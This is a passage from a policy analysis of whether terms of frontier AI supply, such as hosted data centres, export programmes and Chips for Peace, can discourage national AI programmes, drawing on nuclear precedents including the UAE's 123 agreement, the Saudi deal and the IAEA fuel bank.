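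The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* doubts that a second home would solve the problem. It compares frontier AI to the F-35, an American fighter that Australia owns but that needs continual software updates. Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to produce some of the data their aircraft use. AI models change much faster than aircraft, so Australia could negotiate perfect access to one model and find six months later that Anthropic had replaced it. Australia would also need rights to each successor. Even if the servers were in Australia and Australian intelligence agencies had supplied the training data for a defence version, the underlying model would still be subject mainly to American law.

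## Whether the terms of supply can change the answer

Australia's invitation to Anthropic was an attempt to get better terms of supply. A supplier that wants to discourage national frontier programmes can also change the terms. It can give recipients reason to trust that the supply will last, or it can make the supply conditional on their not building a rival. Nuclear suppliers have tried both for decades, but most of the AI versions are still only proposals.

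### The Emirati promise

American companies can't export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until the United States has a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. These are called 123 agreements, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires them. In the one it signed in 2009, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its own territory, which no American partner had promised before.

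*Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the United Arab Emirates buy reactors, fuel and training for 30 years. If the Emirates break their promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the United States may stop cooperating, demand its material and equipment back, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The Emirates also had to accept the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that helps the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear work.

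Washington promised less. It would "endeavor" to take "necessary and feasible" steps to maintain the fuel supply, and it confirmed that no other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons would get better terms.

The Emirates had already announced in a white paper in March 2008 that they would give up enrichment, so the terms of supply probably weren't why they chose to buy fuel abroad. President Obama's letter to Congress describes the agreement as turning that policy into a legal obligation. The terms were still useful because they made it harder for the Emirates to change their mind later.

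### Why few others accepted it

American officials hoped other countries would copy the agreement, which became known as the "gold standard". Three years later none had, and Washington had begun deciding "case by case", according to The National's *US faces dilemma on nuclear treaties*. *The Contrasting Paths of Jordan and The United Arab Emirates* (Fein, 2013) recounts that Jordan refused the same terms. Vietnam's agreement apparently left the promise out too, according to World Politics Review's *Future of Enrichment ‘Gold Standard’ in Doubt After U.S.-Vietnam Nuclear Deal*.

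Only Taiwan was receptive, and World Politics Review notes that other major suppliers don't ask for such a promise. A government that disliked the American terms could buy a reactor elsewhere. It could also see that India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had received American consent to reprocess American-origin fuel.

Saudi Arabia is the most awkward case for conditional supply. In 2008 it said it intended to buy its fuel on the world market, much as the Emirates did. Washington then demanded a binding promise, and Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* reports that Riyadh consistently rejected one. *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026) attributes part of the long delay to Saudi officials insisting on a better deal than the Emirates got.

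Saudi Arabia got its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in July 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) finds that it offers a pathway to enriching uranium up to 20 per cent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium in the Emirati agreement. It doesn't require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol. A two-year joint study must first examine whether enrichment would be economical. But the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Saudis could go ahead after ten years even if the study finds that it wouldn't be.

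Leber and Menton doubt that a serious study would favour Saudi enrichment, since countries with much larger nuclear programmes have found it cheaper to buy fuel. So the Saudis probably want more than cheap fuel. Their crown prince has repeatedly said that the kingdom would match an Iranian bomb, and no fuel contract would address their worry about Iran.

The Saudi terms may also undo the Emirati promise, because the clause about better terms lets the Emirates reopen their agreement. The promise had already come into question after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, when an American congressman said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the Emirates "no longer felt bound", though Dawn reported that the Emirates denied any formal change. When a supplier with many customers offers one of them a concession, the others are likely to ask for it too.

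### Fuel in reserve

Brazil and Argentina learned in the 1970s that Washington could change its fuel terms after a customer had built its plans around them. A fuel bank reduces the damage from such a change. The IAEA has run one in Kazakhstan since October 2019, with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. A country can buy from it only when exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it can't get fuel any other way. The country must also have a full inspection agreement and no inspection dispute pending before the IAEA's board.

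The bank holds only enough uranium to fill one large reactor once, or refuel it three times. The uranium comes as a chemical compound, so the buyer would still need a company to make it into fuel rods, and few countries can do that at home.

The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the plant's operator as saying that nobody had ever asked for any of the fuel. The bank could still be useful, since insurance can reassure people who never claim on it. But no country is known to have given up enrichment because of the bank, and the IAEA doesn't ask buyers to do so.

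In 2006, the World Nuclear Association assumed that customers would have to forgo their own enrichment and reprocessing to get stronger assurances of supply. But talks with countries considering nuclear power showed that this condition was a major barrier. It made the assurances less attractive to the countries they were meant to reassure.

### Threatening to withdraw protection

The United States has had more success restraining allies when it could threaten to withhold something they needed more than fuel. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that a security guarantee may not be enough to keep an ally from building a bomb, whereas the usual view is that the guarantee makes one unnecessary.

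West Germany had a treaty guarantee and hosted American nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of American troops. Its leaders were still interested in a bomb because they couldn't be sure the Americans would stay. In Gerzhoy's account, Washington got them to give up the idea by threatening to end its military protection if they went ahead and assuring them it would continue if they didn't. The threat works only on an ally that depends heavily on its protector, and the assurance gives the ally a reason to comply.

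By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence against security guarantees than it seems, because the United States tended to protect countries that faced serious threats, and more of them might have sought nuclear weapons without a guarantee.

In a generally admiring review, Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, asks what reassures an ally. For a time the United States offered West Germany a part in a jointly run nuclear force. When President Johnson dropped the idea, West German interest in a bomb revived, although US troops were still there. Miller also asks why allies start nuclear programmes at all if they can expect to be threatened. He suggests that the United States had no firm reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

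The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s to give up their nuclear weapons work. South Korea began work on a bomb after the Nixon administration withdrew a division of American troops in 1971, and gave up its French reprocessing plant when the United States threatened the wider relationship. President Carter's plan to withdraw more troops then revived talk in Seoul of building a bomb. Taiwan promised in 1976 not to reprocess, but its scientists kept working towards a weapon. The United States shut the effort down in 1988, after the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute defected with evidence of it.

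Pressure worked in both countries, but not permanently. American troop withdrawals weakened the assurance in South Korea, and Washington needed an informer to learn that Taiwan was breaking its promise.

The same logic appeared in the calculation for a single AI recipient, where threatening to cut off any country that built frontier AI had little effect on one that already expected to lose access. Conditions on supply therefore work only if the recipient trusts that it will keep access by complying.

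### What the AI proposals offer and ask

| Proposal | What the recipient gets | What it gives | How the parties would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted data centres | Guaranteed access to frontier models or computing power | Land, energy, capital and security rules | American operators and export licences, plus the host's control of the site |
| American AI Exports Program | Packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications, with financing | Payment and continued reliance on American suppliers | Export licences and the terms of each deal |
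| Chips for Peace | Cheaper access to models, help in adapting them, computing capacity or cash | Safety rules for frontier AI and help in denying it to non-members | Inspections, reviews by other members, expulsion |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Large numbers of the best chips | Safety rules that satisfy an international agency | A chip registry, audits and controls built into chips |

**Hosted data centres** are the closest to existing practice. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends more secure data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop the host countries overtaking America in computing power. It also wants the US government to promote useful AI applications abroad to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", a policy based on the dampening argument. As Leicht argued, hosting would give the company a reason to defend the host country's access, but the June order shows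 that the US government might not give much weight to the company's losses.

The American AI Exports Program promises recipients "sovereign AI" built from American technology. Chavez (2026) explains in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that sovereignty here means deciding how to configure and use AI systems, while the chips, frontier models and much of the cloud remain under American control. When he wrote in February, the Commerce Department was still collecting companies' views on the program's design, and several companies had asked what would happen if Washington interrupted the service.

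The administration had not publicly guaranteed uninterrupted access or the right to switch suppliers and keep operating, nor had it said whether recipients could add Chinese models. The offer may be good enough for a country that only wants modern software in its hospitals, but it does little for one that wants sovereignty because it distrusts Washington.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe modelled the plan in *Chips for Peace* (2024) on Eisenhower's speech. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and use export controls to keep high-risk systems from non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes something similar for hardware. A country could import large numbers of the best chips only if a new international agency found that it met the agency's standards.

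Neither plan asks members to renounce frontier AI, so neither is equivalent to the Emirati promise. A member that follows the rules may train any model it likes, and Belfield's version would let it buy the chips to do so. These plans would probably make frontier programmes safer but might also make them more common among members.

Belfield's other proposal, which addresses national ambition more directly, is for the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training runs together, in a joint project with companies. This would give allies a share in frontier AI, much as the joint nuclear force would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. The proposal is hard to reconcile with an American order that kept even Anthropic's foreign employees away from the company's models.

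### Sharing in order to build

Some who want to spread AI don't want recipients to stay dependent. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the research centre GovAI, identify three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, the supplier's geopolitical interests, and technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. This third motive is a reason to provide computing power, training and support for local laboratories. A programme that achieved self-determination would leave more countries able to build their own models.

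This makes some conditions self-defeating. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a deal that bars the recipient from developing competing models. That condition would be the purpose of the deal for a supplier worried about a race, but it would give a recipient that wanted self-determination a reason to refuse. They also warn that a supplier that breaks its promises can leave a country more vulnerable than it would have been without any offer.

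It is unclear whether sharing AI dampens or stokes racing. Sharing the gains makes losing the race less harmful, so a lagging state may prefer a dependable share to an expensive gamble. Sharing the technology itself may narrow the gap and persuade a state to enter a race it would otherwise avoid. Money and finished applications are less likely to do this than chips or training methods, but they also do less for self-determination.

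### Promises that outlast a government

American supply terms have changed quickly. The Biden administration wrote a rule that sorted the world into three groups for chip exports, with close allies almost unrestricted and a large middle group. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the Trump administration scrapped it that week, before any country in the middle group could see how the terms worked in practice.

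Even a signed agreement may not settle the terms of supply or ensure they are carried out. The day after announcing the Saudi nuclear deal, President Trump said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and recognising Israel, a condition that isn't in the text. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the deal would come into force in December, but said the incoming Democratic Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

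A treaty would be harder to abandon than a regulation, but the wording of a commitment matters as much as its legal form. In the Pax Silica declaration, members promise to "endeavor to provide access" to partners. Washington also used "endeavor" about Emirati reactor fuel. Chavez suggests firmer terms, such as limits on when Washington may suspend a service and a practical right for partners to leave with their data and systems.

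Suppliers could also imitate the nuclear fuel bank by having a neutral body hold a copy of a frontier model and release it to customers if the supplier cut them off. But unlike uranium, the model would soon be out of date. Unless the supplier kept replacing it, it would offer little more than a downloaded open model already does.

### Checking that nobody is training

A condition against building frontier models also has to be checkable. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't tell by counting chips whether a country is using them to run models or to train them.

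Inspectors could hope to catch an attempt at the frontier because of its size. If the largest training runs reach 8 × 10²⁷ operations in mid-2027, a run a tenth as large would occupy about 190,000 chips of the H100's speed for four months and draw well over 200 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide. A government could use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, but after 40 months the result would be far behind the frontier. Inspectors might easily miss a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, which would need only about 1,400 such chips for four months, and runs of that size would still give people practice for an attempt at the frontier.

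The hard case is a country that already has 190,000 chips for legitimate work. Belfield suggests a registry of chips, random audits, and hardware that confirms a chip's location or limits how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips. Limiting that speed would be especially useful here because it makes it hard to combine chips into a large training cluster. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such controls would stand up to a determined state.

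Renting chips is easier to police than selling them, since the company that runs the data centre can see who is using the chips and for how long. That favours hosted data centres over chip exports, though a recipient might object to being monitored. Recipients can also negotiate weaker inspections. The Saudi arrangement, for example, appears to cover only sites where Americans and Saudis work together, so a separate Saudi plant could lie outside it.

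If a country breaks its promise, the supplier needs something it can take back. O'Keefe worries about members who leave with the chips and model weights they have received. The United States can demand the return of reactor fuel, but it can't recall a downloaded model or what an engineer has learned. It can still stop selling new chips, and Belfield argues that this threat lasts because chips become outdated quickly.

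### Suppliers who ask for less

Supply conditions are weakest when a rival offers the same thing without them, and for most AI models that rival is China. A government that dislikes the terms of an American access deal can download Kimi or Qwen without accepting any conditions. O'Keefe foresaw in 2024 that his scheme might have to compete with less demanding Chinese offers, and China's open models have improved a great deal since then.

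Washington has more leverage when it supplies the best chips. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries. Huawei is the obvious challenger, but Chinese developers are short of computing power, so Huawei may have few good chips to sell abroad for now. If that changes, conditions on chips could fail as the nuclear gold standard did.

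### Has any offer changed a country's plans?

No government is known to have cancelled or shrunk a frontier AI programme in return for access. Meanwhile, by Chavez's count, the number of government-backed sovereign AI projects grew from about 40 in 2024 to nearly 130 by January 2026, in more than 50 countries. Most of these projects don't aim at the frontier, and nobody knows how many there would have been without American offers, so the count can't show that the offers failed.

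The United Arab Emirates is the closest thing to a test of whether the terms of supply matter. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues listed it among the countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities. The UAE then secured privileged access to American chips, but K2-V2, a model one of its universities released that December, was far below frontier scale. The deal may have persuaded the UAE to settle for less, but it couldn't have bought enough chips to train a frontier model without US approval anyway.

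Washington doesn't seem to have asked them to stay away from the frontier, either. According to Chavez, the administration signalled in May 2025 that it would support frontier-scale training in the Gulf. It did ask them to distance themselves from China.
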